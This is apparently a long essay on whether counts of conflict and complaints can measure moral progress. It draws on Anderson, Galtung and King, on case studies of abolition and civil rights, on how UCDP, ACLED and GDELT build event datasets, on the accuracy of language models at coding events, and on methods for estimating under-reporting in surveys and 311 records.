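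Kitcher tries to extend his argument to the modern world, where he says people depend on each other across much greater distances. This is plausible for some problems. A country that ignores a disease among its poorest residents may well see it spread to the others. But mistreating a group probably doesn't always eventually harm the people who do it.

Buchanan also objects on moral grounds. He argues that the core of the modern idea of human rights is that people have standing simply because they are human, whatever their capacity to help or threaten others. An AI system that measured moral progress by disruption would in effect return to the older view that standing depends on that capacity, because it would leave out people who can't disrupt anything.

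### Why less contention can be a bad sign

If the powerful can have quiet without remedying anything, they may not change until someone disturbs it. In *Moral bias and corrective practices*, Elizabeth Anderson (2015) argues roughly this from the history of American abolitionism. White abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule and to the equality of all people before God, but these principles didn't settle the dispute because defenders of slavery disagreed about how they applied. Asking slaveholders to imagine trading places with the people they enslaved worked no better. Even reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together, did not clearly favour abolition, because white people on both sides shared authoritarian, biblical and racist premises.

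Anderson's explanation is that power biases moral judgment, and that powerful people who talk mainly to each other cannot correct the bias. The Prindle Institute's podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) describes her alternative as moral inquiry that is closer to science, with experiments in living and techniques for removing bias. One such technique is contention, which includes the many ways people press claims against others, from petitions and lawsuits to strikes, flight and revolt. A slaveholder can more easily dismiss an abstract argument about human equality than go on thinking that enslaved people are content when they keep running away.

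Kitcher accepts something close to this. He writes in his reply that past moral progress has depended heavily on fortunate power relations, and that it came when the voices of excluded people "became too loud to ignore." He hopes a better method of discussion would make progress depend less on luck. He also concedes to Buchanan that his own account of ideal conversation said too little about how people reason with one another.

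A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing Anderson's article *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices*, objects that animals, children and future generations cannot organise mass resistance, yet there are laws to protect all of them. The reader also thinks that the truth has a natural advantage in argument, whereas force gives the advantage to the stronger side. The first point is a good objection to the view that only mass resistance can improve a group's treatment, but Anderson doesn't need so strong a view. Railton also mentions children and future generations, and suggests that other people come to include them in their own interests and act for them. The same point is a serious objection to using conflict counts to measure moral progress, because a country could double the suffering of its farm animals without a single additional protest.

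Conflict can also push against moral progress, as when people march and riot to keep others out of their schools and neighbourhoods. Railton allows that the pressure he describes can work towards excluding some interests as well as including others. Neither rising nor falling conflict is therefore a sign of progress in general. Whether a change in conflict reflects progress depends on who is pressing which claim and how others respond.

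Peace researchers have terms for the difference between quiet and justice. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist who helped found the field, distinguished negative peace, the absence of violence, from positive peace, which he defined in his 1969 article *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* as the absence of structural violence. He used "structural violence" to mean avoidable harm that social arrangements cause without anyone attacking the victims. In his example, a husband who beats his wife commits personal violence, but when a million husbands keep a million wives in ignorance, the violence is structural.

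King drew a similar distinction in his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), where he criticised white moderates for preferring "a negative peace which is the absence of tension" to "a positive peace which is the presence of justice". He argued that nonviolent protesters in Birmingham exposed existing tension so that people could deal with it.

A count of clashes measures negative peace. Measuring positive peace would require information about things like early deaths and schooling, along with some standard for which harms a society could have avoided. King's letter also implies that negative peace will get worse for a while during a successful struggle against injustice. Two cases of progress that hardly anyone now disputes provide a test of this prediction.

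### The abolition of slavery

Between 1790 and 1860 the number of people enslaved in the United States rose from about 700,000 to nearly 4 million, according to the census. Open conflict over slavery was rare for most of that time. In August 1831 Nat Turner led a revolt in Virginia. The rebels killed about 55 white people, and white militias and mobs killed dozens of Black people in return. No later slave revolt in the country matched Turner's. From 1854 settlers in Kansas fought over whether to allow slavery there, and the historian Dale Watts counted 56 political killings up to 1861. The Civil War then killed about 620,000 soldiers by the traditional estimate, or about 750,000 by J. David Hacker's 2011 estimate from census data. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in December 1865.

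An AI system that scored each year of American history by deaths in political conflict would have rated the 1840s highly, if it excluded the wars with Mexico and the Seminoles, and 1861 to 1865 as by far the worst period. Yet in 1850, a very good year by this measure, Americans held 3.2 million people in slavery.

The quiet years were violent too. Overseers whipped people, and traders sold children away from their parents. But enslaved people were almost always the victims, and the law mostly permitted this violence, so officials had little reason to record it.

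Abolition still looks bad by this measure even if an analyst leaves out the war as an extreme event and compares the years before it with the years after. Political killings in Kansas before the war came to about eight a year. The Equal Justice Initiative, a legal and historical organisation in Alabama, has documented about 2,000 lynchings of Black people between 1865 and 1876, or around 170 a year. In Memphis, white mobs killed 46 Black people in three days in May 1866.

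Any judgment of the period after the war should include those killings, which show how little protection freed people had. But comparing them with the figures for the 1850s is misleading, because the killings were fairly visible, while the violence of slavery went largely unrecorded. An analyst could wait for the numbers to fall, as they eventually did, but she would then be judging abolition several decades late, after much else had changed.

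The analyst might instead divide the violence by purpose, separating violence meant to keep people enslaved from violence meant to free them. Turner's revolt and the killings of Black people that followed it would then be counted separately. This is more sensible, but the Civil War, the largest item, is hard to classify. The Union went to war to prevent secession and made emancipation a war aim only later, and many of its soldiers cared little about slavery. The analyst also has to decide beforehand that violence against slavery differs morally from violence in its defence. She would be right, but she was supposed to use the conflict figures to help reach that judgment.

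### The civil rights movement

The second case begins with a measure that worked fairly well. The Tuskegee Institute, a Black college in Alabama, kept records of lynchings from 1882. It counted 230 victims in 1892, 161 of them Black, and none in 1952. Mobs were murdering fewer people in public, surely mostly because the public had become less willing to tolerate lynching and officials less willing to allow it. Some of the decline may also reflect migration out of the South or a shift to less public ways of intimidating people. Tracking a single kind of violence over sixty years can provide a useful indicator when that violence serves almost no purpose except domination.

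A count of lynchings is much less useful for judging a single year. The count for 1952 was zero, but Southern states still segregated schools by law and kept most of their Black citizens from voting.

Over the next fifteen years conflict rose steeply. King wrote his letter during the Birmingham campaign in the spring of 1963, when the police commissioner, Bull Connor, turned dogs and fire hoses on marchers, many of them children. In May the city's business leaders agreed to desegregate lunch counters and fitting rooms. According to a widely cited count, there were 758 demonstrations and 14,733 arrests in 186 American cities over the following ten weeks. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in July 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in August 1965. According to the US Commission on Civil Rights, the proportion of eligible Black adults in Mississippi who were registered to vote rose from 6.7% before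 the Voting Rights Act to 59.8% in 1967.

Conflict did not fall when these laws passed. Five days after President Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act, a riot began in Watts, a Black neighbourhood of Los Angeles, in which 34 people died and police made nearly 4,000 arrests. In July 1967, 43 people died in a riot in Detroit and police made more than 7,000 arrests. A yearly count of deaths and arrests would have shown a moral decline from 1952 to 1967, even though Black Americans gained more legal protection in those years than in any period since Reconstruction.

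Comparing Birmingham with Albany, Georgia, shows an even bigger problem with the measure. In 1961 and 1962, Albany's police chief, Laurie Pritchett, told his officers to arrest demonstrators by the hundred but not to beat them in front of the cameras. Albany had less violence than Birmingham, but the city conceded almost nothing. Ranking the two cities by how peacefully they dealt with protest would have put Albany first.

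Measuring over a longer period helps only a little. By the mid-1970s mass arrests of civil rights marchers and large urban riots had become rare again, despite bitter disputes such as the one over school busing in Boston. An analyst who compared 1952 with 1975 would find two fairly quiet years. She could not tell from the conflict figures that Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting in 1952 but not in 1975. She would need voter registration figures for that, and once she had them, the conflict figures would add little.

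Splitting conflict by type is more helpful. Most of the conflict in the summer of 1963 was peaceful protest followed by arrest. Killings were far rarer. The Civil Rights Memorial in Montgomery lists 41 people who died between 1954 and 1968, fewer than three a year. An AI system that added demonstrations, arrests and murders together would mostly be counting peaceful protesters. Counting each type separately removes the worst of the error.

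But attacks on the movement also rose as it grew. In the summer of 1964, during a ten-week campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, opponents bombed or burned 37 churches and police made 1,062 arrests. Segregationists had more reason to burn churches once activists were registering voters inside them, so even a count restricted to violence against Black citizens and their allies would have shown matters getting worse when the movement was close to winning.

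The most promising fix is to look at the order of events. Protests that stop after the authorities change a law or open a hospital are better evidence of progress than protests that stop after mass arrests. An AI system with dated records of protests, arrests and new laws could often tell these sequences apart, and would have distinguished Birmingham from Albany within a year or so. The order of events can still mislead, since a government can pass a law it doesn't enforce, and people can give up because they are tired. To find out why people stopped protesting, someone would have to know what they were complaining about and check whether it has changed.

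## Can software count conflicts reliably?

An AI system could tell Birmingham from Albany only with a dated record of who did what to whom. Political scientists call such a record an event dataset, and they have built several, mostly from news reports. Building one is largely reading and sorting, which language models do quickly and cheaply, but they can count only the events that somebody reported, however accurately they read.

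### From a news report to a row of data

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, publishes conflict statistics that go back to 1946. In *Abstractive Event Analysis of Armed Conflicts*, Simon, Olsen and colleagues (2025) show how UCDP analysts coded a news story dated 25 May 2014. It reported that at least eight militants and two soldiers died the previous evening in a gun battle in Landi Kotal, in north-western Pakistan. It also mentioned three bombings elsewhere that killed six soldiers and a civilian.

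The analysts first find such stories by searching a news archive every month for words like "dead", "wounded" and "massacre" (Högbladh, *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook*, 2026). The main sources are international wire services and BBC translations of local news.

Next, analysts decide whether a story describes an event. UCDP defines an event as an incident at a particular time and place in which a government or organised group used armed force and at least one person died as a direct result. The gun battle qualifies. The bombings may qualify as separate events, so an analyst has to keep their seven deaths out of the record for Landi Kotal. If a second newspaper reports ten deaths in the same district, she has to recognise that it is the same battle and not enter it twice.

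She then fills in the details, which requires interpreting the story. The story called one side "militants" and "terrorists" without naming a group, but UCDP's record names the TTP, the Pakistani Taliban. An analyst could only have got that from knowing who was fighting there. The record also turns "late yesterday" into 24 May and lists two deaths on the government's side and eight on the other. Where sources disagree about deaths, UCDP gives a low, a best and a high estimate.

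In a second pass, analysts search local media, reports from human rights groups and social media to clear up doubtful cases. More than 50 automatic tests then flag likely mistakes, such as a town in the wrong province, but only a person may change a record. About 15 analysts do this work, and many follow the same countries for years.

### What UCDP, ACLED and GDELT count

UCDP sorts organised violence into three kinds: conflicts that involve a state, conflicts between other armed groups, and one-sided violence against civilians. It lists a conflict for a calendar year only if the conflict kills at least 25 people that year, and it applies this threshold to each pair of opponents separately. If a government fights two rebel groups over the same issue and each fight kills 20 people, UCDP lists no conflict, even though 40 people died.

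ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data), a non-profit organisation, sets no minimum number of deaths for the events it records. It defines political violence as force that a group uses for a political purpose or with distinct political effects, and it also records demonstrations of three or more people. Its researchers use sources in over 75 languages and publish data every week. They have rules against double counting, so an airstrike during a ground battle counts as part of the battle. When reports give different death tolls, the researchers enter the lowest credible figure, and when no report gives a figure, they enter zero.

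According to *LEMONADE* (2025), a multilingual dataset that Semnani and colleagues built from ACLED's records, about 200 experts code those records, and each record goes through three stages of review. ACLED also checked 1,265 randomly chosen events against its own rules and found 5 with the wrong event type, 12 with an inaccurate location, 32 with a missing participant and 30 with other problems.

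The Global Database of Events, Language and Tone (GDELT) uses software instead of human coders to scan articles from thousands of news outlets and assign each reported action to a category in CAMEO, a standard scheme for coding conflict and cooperation. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes a strong bias towards English, which leaves out much local-language reporting from sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. Automation also makes duplicates harder to avoid. A program that reads three differently worded stories about Landi Kotal may well record three battles instead of one. Simon and colleagues note that older rule-based systems in political science tend to overcount events.

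| | UCDP | ACLED | GDELT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Organised violence that kills at least one person | Political violence, demonstrations and some related developments | Reported actions between political actors, from cooperation to assault |
| Death threshold | 25 a year for a conflict to enter the yearly list | None | None |
| Sources | Wire services and translated local news, then specialised sources | Local, national and international sources in over 75 languages | Online news, with a strong bias towards English |
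| Human checking | About 15 analysts code every event | About 200 experts code events, with three stages of review | Nobody checks each record |

The newest yearly figures, from Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), show 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, the most since 1946, and about 244,600 deaths from all organised violence. One-sided violence accounted for about 76,500 of these deaths and fighting between non-state groups for about 14,500, which leaves roughly 153,600 in conflicts that involved a state. Raleigh (2025), who heads ACLED, reports more than 205,400 violent events and around 244,700 deaths from mid-November 2024 to mid-November 2025. GDELT's event records contain no death counts, so it has no comparable total.

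The two death totals are almost identical, but this is mostly a coincidence, because the organisations' counts for Sudan differ sharply. In the first eleven months of 2025, ACLED recorded just over 4,200 civilians killed in attacks by the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, and called this a likely undercount. UCDP's worldwide figure for one-sided violence grew more than fivefold in 2025, by over 60,000 deaths. Uppsala University says the major reason was the massacres that followed an RSF-led alliance's capture of the city of El Fasher. ACLED acknowledges that its Sudan death figures are lower than other estimates. To reach a similar total, it must have counted many deaths elsewhere that UCDP did not, which is plausible because it has no threshold and defines violence more broadly.

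The datasets also differ on whether conflict got worse. Raleigh writes that conflict stabilised at its recent peak in 2025 rather than rising. ACLED's count of events fell slightly, from 208,219 to 204,605, as portal.hr reports. Deaths in UCDP's data rose from 188,000 in 2024 to 245,000 in 2025, according to PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo. An AI system could therefore report a 2% improvement or a 30% deterioration for roughly the same year. Both could be accurate, since slightly fewer attacks can kill far more people.

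The figures also change after publication. *Organized violence 1989–2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims* (Davies, Pettersson and colleagues, 2025) gave UCDP's first total for 2024 as almost 160,000 deaths, so UCDP has apparently added some 28,000 since. If UCDP had counted 175,000 deaths for 2025, that would have been a rise from the first 2024 figure but a fall from the revised one. UCDP also adds old killings when truth commissions and similar bodies uncover them, so the most recent year may often look better than it will later. The monthly figures are even less settled, because UCDP drops some provisional events and adds others before the yearly release.

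### How a threshold can reverse a trend

Suppose a government is fighting five rebel groups in five separate disputes. In the first year, four of the disputes kill 26 people each and the fifth kills 5, for a total of 109 deaths. In the second year, each of the five kills 24, for a total of 120. Deaths rise by 10%, yet the number of conflicts above UCDP's threshold falls from four to zero. With a threshold of 20 deaths, the number would rise from four to five.

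UCDP's event dataset partly avoids this problem. It includes events from years below the threshold if the same opponents crossed it in some other year. That restores the four older disputes in the second year, but not the fifth, which has never killed 25 people in a year. The events would add up to 104 deaths in the first year and 96 in the second, a decline of about 8%, even though the killing got worse.

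UCDP's analysts search further when a few more deaths would bring a conflict up to the threshold. This makes the list more accurate, but the number of conflicts depends partly on how hard they search. An AI system with data on the underlying deaths could reduce this problem by reporting results at several thresholds.

Changing the list of sources can have the same effect. UCDP lets its sources change from year to year, because, Högbladh argues, news agencies open and close offices and redirect their attention, so a fixed list would produce a poor sample. She thinks it is better to use whatever sources help identify all of each year's conflicts. This is reasonable, but some changes in the data may then come from better searching. Clarke, cited in Parkinson's *Unreported Realities* (2023), found that protest datasets built from local-language sources in the Middle East contain considerably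 more events than most ready-made datasets. A project that added Arabic newspapers halfway through a decade could easily report a rise in protests even if the actual number had fallen.

### How well language models code events

Judged against human analysts, small language models do fairly well on plain facts and badly on anything that requires background knowledge. Simon and colleagues trained five models on stories that UCDP had coded before 2021 and tested them on 648 stories about events from 2022 onwards. The best model matched the analysts on an average of 72% of details across four kinds. The highest scores by any model were 81% for deaths, 74% for the two sides, 74% for dates and 65% for places.

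The models did much worse on what had changed since their training. When the first-named side in a story was a government or group that had not appeared in their training, the two models the researchers examined identified it correctly 26% and 32% of the time. When the analysts had recorded a range of dates, usually because the story said something like "last week", accuracy on dates fell below 40%. For 7% of the events, the analysts' best estimate was zero deaths, which implies that they doubted the report, so a model would have to identify unreliable reports to match their estimates.

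The test used only English-language stories and covered countries unevenly. UCDP has more than 12,000 events from Brazil, but the collection included only four of them. The scores therefore don't show how well the models would handle Brazilian newspapers.

In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) looked more closely at differences between places. They had models sort 1,000 ACLED events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon into six types, such as battles, protests and violence against civilians. Four small general-purpose models agreed with ACLED on 65% to 79% of the Nigerian events and 62% to 70% of the Cameroonian ones. Two models that the researchers had trained on 81,104 African ACLED events agreed with it on 94% to 97%.

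By comparison, ACLED's own review found the wrong event type in only 0.4% of records. That figure may be too low, because ACLED was checking its own work. But the models also had an easy test, because they read short English descriptions that ACLED's researchers had already written. They didn't have to find the event in the news, decide whether the report was believable or check whether someone had already recorded it.

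Errors matter most for a measure of progress when they are mostly in one direction. Gemma 3 4B, one of the general-purpose models, labelled 18% of the battles in Cameroon as violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake. In Nigeria, Mistral 7B was 22.5 percentage points less likely to recognise violence against civilians when state forces had committed it. Software with that flaw would make a government look more peaceful than it was. If soldiers replaced rebels as the main killers of civilians, the country would appear to improve even if attacks on civilians were just as frequent.

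Wording also affected the labels. When Muki and Owolabi added the phrase "using excessive force" to descriptions of Nigerian events, the predicted label changed in 19% of cases, compared with about 4% for neutral changes. Their highest figure, 67% for "violating human rights" in Cameroon, is based on only six cases and deserves little weight. Such phrases hardly changed the labels predicted by the specially trained models.

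Muki and Owolabi also find bias in the specially trained models, which labelled events involving Nigerian state forces as violence against civilians about 31 percentage points less often than events involving other groups. This evidence is weaker, because state forces may have committed fewer such attacks in the sample. One of the two models correctly identified attacks by state forces and by others at nearly the same rate, which suggests that much of the gap reflects a real difference in how often they attacked civilians.

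A model can also choose the right label without following the coding rules. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, tested four small models on a 15-category scheme derived from CAMEO. The scheme draws fine distinctions. For example, a prisoner's hunger strike is coded as a threat when announced, a protest when carried out, and yielding when ended after negotiations. Detailed instructions raised the models' average score from 0.457 to 0.633, on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare categories count as much as common ones. An older system designed for this task scored 0.824. When the models only had to tell conflict from cooperation, they scored 0.914.

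He and colleagues then reversed the order of the entries in the instructions without changing the rules, and 21% of the answers changed. That much inconsistency would be unacceptable in a human coder. If a team tidied up its instructions between years, its data could show a rise or fall in protests that never happened. To avoid this, the team would have to recode the earlier years with the new instructions, which is tedious for people but easy for software.

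All of these studies used small models, with at most nine billion parameters, and much more capable ones are already available. Larger models would probably do better on dates, unfamiliar groups and fine distinctions, so the scores are best used to identify which parts of the job are hard. For now, researchers mostly recommend that humans and models share the work. Simon and colleagues want human coders to use such systems as a tool and check the results, and *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025) likewise concludes that the models are not good independent annotators.

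### Events that never reach the news

Software that coded every news report correctly would still get the trend wrong if the news covered a changing share of events. Recorded events equal actual events multiplied by the reporting rate, the share of events that get reported. If attacks in a province fall from 100 a year to 70 while new phone masts raise the reporting rate from 40% to 80%, recorded attacks rise from 40 to 56.

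There is good evidence that mobile phone coverage affects reporting. Weidmann (2015), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, used a military dataset covering almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan and checked which ones appeared in the international news. Attacks in areas with phone coverage were more likely to appear. Phone coverage seemed to increase violence in the news-based data but had no effect in the military data.

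Weidmann also devised a test that needs no military records. An attack that kills 20 people will probably make the news even without phone coverage, while a minor shooting may not. If phones seem to increase small attacks much more than large ones, the apparent effect probably comes from reporting. Pierskalla and Hollenbach had found in a 2013 study that phone coverage increased violence in Africa. Weidmann applied his test to their study and found the pattern that reporting bias would produce. He concludes that this bias could account for much of their result. *A re-assessment of reporting bias in event-based violence data* (2017) added several sensitivity analyses, which estimate how much this bias could matter.

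An AI system could use the same test on trends. If a country's records show more minor incidents while deadly attacks stay level, better reporting is a likely explanation. The system could correct its counts by dividing them by the reporting rate if that rate were known and stable, but Parkinson, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, gives reasons to doubt that it is either. She interviewed 15 journalists who worked in the Middle East and Africa and found that coverage varied between places and over time in ways that outsiders could not easily predict.

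Some of the variation comes from journalists' access. Agence France-Presse, one of UCDP's most frequent sources, stopped sending journalists to rebel-held parts of Syria and buying freelance work from there, to avoid encouraging people to take extreme risks. One reporter in Iraqi Kurdistan said many colleagues ignored things to keep their contacts. More than half of those Parkinson interviewed had received credible threats.

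Editors influence the news stories that software uses to count conflicts. One reporter in sub-Saharan Africa got many readers only when she mentioned Donald Trump, and her editor told her to bring in his administration as often as possible. Another sold an article about child marriage only after adding a tenuous link to al-Qaeda. Editors can also change who appears to be fighting. During the war in Yugoslavia, the BBC's Allan Little wanted to write about "Bosnian government forces", but his editors preferred "Muslim forces". Software that codes the editors' version would record a religious group instead of a government.

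Fifteen interviews can't establish how large these distortions are, but comparisons with official records also suggest distortion. Shaver's *Research Portfolio* describes work with colleagues comparing news-based datasets with administrative records from Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines and elsewhere. It reports that the news-based data are often systematically skewed.

UCDP recorded 14,500 deaths in fighting between non-state groups in 2025, the fewest since 2013. DW, the German broadcaster, reports a particularly notable drop in killings between Mexican drug cartels. UCDP can count a killing as part of a conflict between two cartels only if someone reports enough to identify both, and Parkinson cites research which found that Mexican journalists had become less specific about organised crime as attacks on the press increased. The cartels may have killed fewer people, and nobody has shown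 that vaguer reporting caused the drop, but the event data alone can't rule that out.

Better models can correct mistakes about what a text contains. They should more often recognize that "last week" means a range of dates, that two stories describe one battle, and that a newly named group is the armed wing of an old one. They can also read local newspapers in languages that small teams of analysts don't know. This may be their most valuable contribution, because it adds events that the English-language press missed.

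Software can't recover an attack that nobody reported. A model could use phone coverage, press freedom or satellite pictures of burned villages to estimate how many attacks are missing, but researchers would need an independent record to check the estimate against, like the military data Weidmann used. Few countries have one. An army's log of insurgent attacks would also be little help in finding out how many civilians the army itself had killed.

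### What event data leave out by design

Some harms are missing from conflict data even when newspapers report them in full, because the definitions exclude them. Neither UCDP nor ACLED would normally count a man beating or killing his wife at home, because no organised group is involved and the violence usually has no political purpose. The United Nations estimates that partners or relatives killed about 51,100 women and girls in 2023, equal to roughly a fifth of the deaths that UCDP counted from all organised violence in 2025. UCDP also excludes state killings of prisoners from its category of one-sided violence, so a government would improve its score if it shot opponents in prison instead of in the street.

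Conflict counts also tend to miss coercion that meets no resistance. ACLED records a battle when an armed group fights its way into a town. If the defenders leave before the group arrives, ACLED records a "non-violent transfer of territory", which doesn't count as political violence. If the group then demands a share of every harvest and the farmers always comply, there may be nothing further to record until someone refuses.

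ACLED counts even open protest only when it takes certain forms. It doesn't count a strike as a protest unless the strikers also demonstrate, and it leaves out individual hunger strikes, even political ones. Most everyday disputes are even further from meeting its definitions. For example, a ten-year court case between neighbours over a fence will not appear in ACLED's data unless the dispute draws a crowd and someone turns violent.

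## What can complaint records show about people's grievances?

Complaint records describe small grievances that conflict data leave out, such as a dispute between neighbours over a fence, often in the complainant's own words. Cities, courts, banks and ombudsmen hold many millions of these records, and an AI system could read them all. But it could not treat the number of complaints as the number of grievances, because most people who suffer a harm never complain to anyone who keeps a record.

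### How a harm becomes a complaint

In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) divide the path from a harm to a claim into three steps called naming, blaming and claiming. One of their examples is asbestosis, a lung disease that shipyard workers got from installing asbestos insulation. For a long time, the workers expected to have trouble breathing after ten years in the job. Naming happened when they began to see their condition as a problem. Blaming happened when a worker held his employer or the manufacturer responsible, and claiming happened when he told them so and asked for a remedy. If the employer refused or kept him waiting, the claim became a dispute.

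To blame someone, in this sense, a person has to feel wronged and think that something could be done about it, however unlikely that is. Complaining about the weather therefore doesn't express a grievance. But people can change their minds about whether something was bad luck or a wrong. A farmer who regards a flood as an act of God has no grievance, but she acquires one if she reads that officials neglected the dam, even though the damage is the same. A society can thus gain many grievances without any new harm, just because people have learned more or come to expect more.

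Only a small fraction of harms become disputes, and Felstiner and colleagues report that most drop out early. People don't notice the harm, or don't blame anyone, or tell a friend but not the person they hold responsible. They argue that a theory of disputing based only on courts would be like a theory of politics based only on votes when most people don't vote. They also suspect that social position affects who gets through the early steps. If so, reforms like waiving court fees mostly help people who have already decided to sue. Similarly, a city that improves its complaint website could hear even more from residents who were already good at complaining.

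Counting the harms themselves would be better, but that requires a definition of harm. If a researcher imposes her own, she may leave out things that people mind very much. If she lets each person decide, two people will classify the same experience differently. Asking people about harm can also change their answers, since a worker who describes his breathing to an interviewer may start to think he is ill.

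Documents can sometimes reveal problems that people haven't complained about. Felstiner and colleagues point out that researchers could find house buyers with unfair loans by inspecting their contracts. This was slow work in 1980, but a language model could read a million contracts and find borrowers who don't know they have anything to complain about. Someone would still have to tell it which terms are unfair.

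### Asking people instead of waiting for them to complain

Legal needs surveys find many of the harms that people noticed but never took to an office, mainly by avoiding the word "legal" in their questions. Asked whether she has had a legal problem, a cleaner whose employer withheld her last month's wages may well say no, because she associates the law with police and judges. She will probably say yes if the interviewer asks whether an employer has failed to pay her. Researchers call her problem justiciable, meaning it raises a legal issue whether or not she sees it that way or does anything about it.

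The World Justice Project, a non-profit organisation that studies the rule of law, has run the largest of these surveys. It says it questioned more than 100,000 people in over 100 countries and jurisdictions between 2017 and 2024. Interviewers ask which problems people have had, where they looked for help, whether the problem is over and how it affected their lives. In the organisation's 2019 report on 101 countries, 49% of respondents had had at least one legal problem in the previous two years, and 17% of those had taken it to an authority or other third party. So about eight in every 100 respondents did something that might have left a record.

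The United Nations has adopted a similar measure, indicator 16.3.3, to track access to justice under the Sustainable Development Goals, which governments agreed in 2015. The UN Development Programme, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, are jointly responsible for it. Their *SDG indicator metadata* (2021) defines it as the share of people with a dispute in the past two years who tried to resolve it through a formal or informal channel, such as a court, a village elder or a religious leader.

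Four survey questions are enough to compute this measure. Interviewers ask whether a person has had any of the listed kinds of dispute, such as one over land, wages, debt or rent. They then ask which dispute was the most recent, where the person took it and, if nowhere, why not. The last question identifies people who needed no help, for example because they settled directly with the other side, so that the calculation can leave them out.

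Suppose 400 people in a sample had a dispute, of whom 150 needed no help and 100 went to a court, an elder or a similar authority. The indicator excludes the 150 who needed no help, so it is 100 divided by 250, or 40%. Dividing by all 400 would give 25% and make the justice system look worse than it is. But excluding people who needed no help relies on the reasons people give for not seeking it. If 50 people who used to say that the court was too far away now say they didn't need it, the indicator rises to 50%, although nobody has received any more help.

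The indicator also doesn't show whether disputes are becoming rarer. If the number of people with disputes doubled and the same proportion reached a court or an elder, the indicator would stay at 40%. It doesn't show whether the court or elder treated them fairly, either. Someone who thinks of progress as having fewer problems would learn more from the answers to the first question, about which disputes people have had, than from the official percentage.

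Little data is available for the indicator so far. Our World in Data's *United Nations Sustainable Development Goals* (2026), which copies the UN's database, had figures for only 11 countries and territories at the end of July 2026, among them Colombia, Ghana, Lesotho and Tunisia. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) lists the indicator without any results, because the three agencies had submitted none. UNDP staff write that most countries don't yet run the surveys routinely, and cite an estimate that 1.4 billion people have unmet civil justice needs.

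Some of the existing figures aren't comparable either. Canada's metadata page, *Indicator 16.3.3*, describes a substitute that covers only serious disputes over three years, while the standard version covers all disputes over two years. The longer period may not matter much, since UNDP, UNODC and OECD cite an experiment in which extending the period from one year to three had only a modest effect on how many problems people reported. Leaving out less serious disputes probably matters more, because people are presumably more likely to seek help with serious ones.

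Surveys miss some grievances too. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, observe that even a well-designed survey cannot record injuries that people have not perceived. People also conceal things from interviewers. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2025* (2025) gives 15% as the median share of sexual assault victims who had reported the crime to the authorities, across countries with data for 2010 to 2024. It warns that victims under-report such crimes in surveys as well. The calculation leaves out victims who tell neither the authorities nor an interviewer, so the true share may be well below 15%.

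A survey can record only the problems its designers thought to list. Felstiner and colleagues made this criticism of legal needs studies in 1980, writing that the measure of need always reflects the researcher's theory and values.

### Few problems or few reports?

Surveys like these are repeated every few years at best, while complaints arrive every day and include an address, so a way to correct complaint records for people who don't report would be very useful. As with attacks that never reach the news, the difficulty is that a low count may mean few problems or few reports. A record of 40 broken streetlights in a district is equally consistent with 40 that were all reported and 400 of which residents reported one in ten.

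*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) gives a way to separate how often problems occur in public places from how often people report them. Many North American cities let residents report fallen trees, potholes and similar problems through a service usually called 311. Several people often report the same fallen tree, and the city links their reports to one incident. The first report establishes that the tree is down, so the rate of further reports after it shows how quickly people in that neighbourhood report problems.

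The calculation in its simplest form is short. For each incident, the researchers start a clock at the first report and stop it when the city inspects or repairs the problem, or after 100 days at most. They then divide the number of repeat reports by the number of days on all the clocks:

reporting rate = total repeat reports ÷ total days observed

Liu and colleagues have to choose the stopping time carefully, because ending each observation period just before the second report would leave no repeats to count anywhere. They prove that the estimate is sound as long as the start and stop times depend on the reporting rate only through the reports already received.

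The method assumes that reports of an incident follow a Poisson process, meaning that they arrive independently of each other and at a constant average rate. The chance that an incident lasting a given number of days gets at least one report is then 1 − e^(−rate × days), where the rate is the average number of reports per day and e is about 2.718.

Suppose two districts each have 100 broken streetlights in a year, and each light stays broken for 10 days. District A receives 0.2 repeat reports a day for each known fault, and District B receives 0.05.

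| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that occurred | 100 | 100 |
| Reporting rate per day | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Average wait for a first report, if nobody repairs the fault | 5 days | 20 days |
| Chance of any report within 10 days | 86% | 39% |
| Faults that reach the records | About 86 | About 39 |

The records make District A look more than twice as badly maintained as District B, though the two are identical. Dividing 86 by 0.86 and 39 by 0.39 gives the correct figure of 100 for each district.

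The correction depends on how long faults last, which nobody knows for unreported faults. If lights in District B actually stay broken for 20 days, the chance of a report is 63%, and dividing by 39% would considerably overstate the number of faults. Liu and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by estimating how long people take to report incidents rather than how many incidents went unreported.

For New York, the researchers used 223,416 requests about street trees that the public made to the city's parks department between June 2017 and June 2020. The department marks duplicates only when it inspects a tree, so they dropped requests that had no inspection. Further cleaning left 81,638 incidents. The full model also adjusts for the kind of problem, the condition of the tree and the inspector's assessment of the risk.

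New Yorkers reported similar problems about twice as quickly in Manhattan as in Queens. The estimated average delay before someone reported a typical hazardous tree was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For roots damaging a pavement or sewer, the delay was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Reporting rates differed by up to a factor of three between smaller areas. Neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents tended to report faster, and neighbourhoods with more Black residents tended to report more slowly, though each of these associations was modest.

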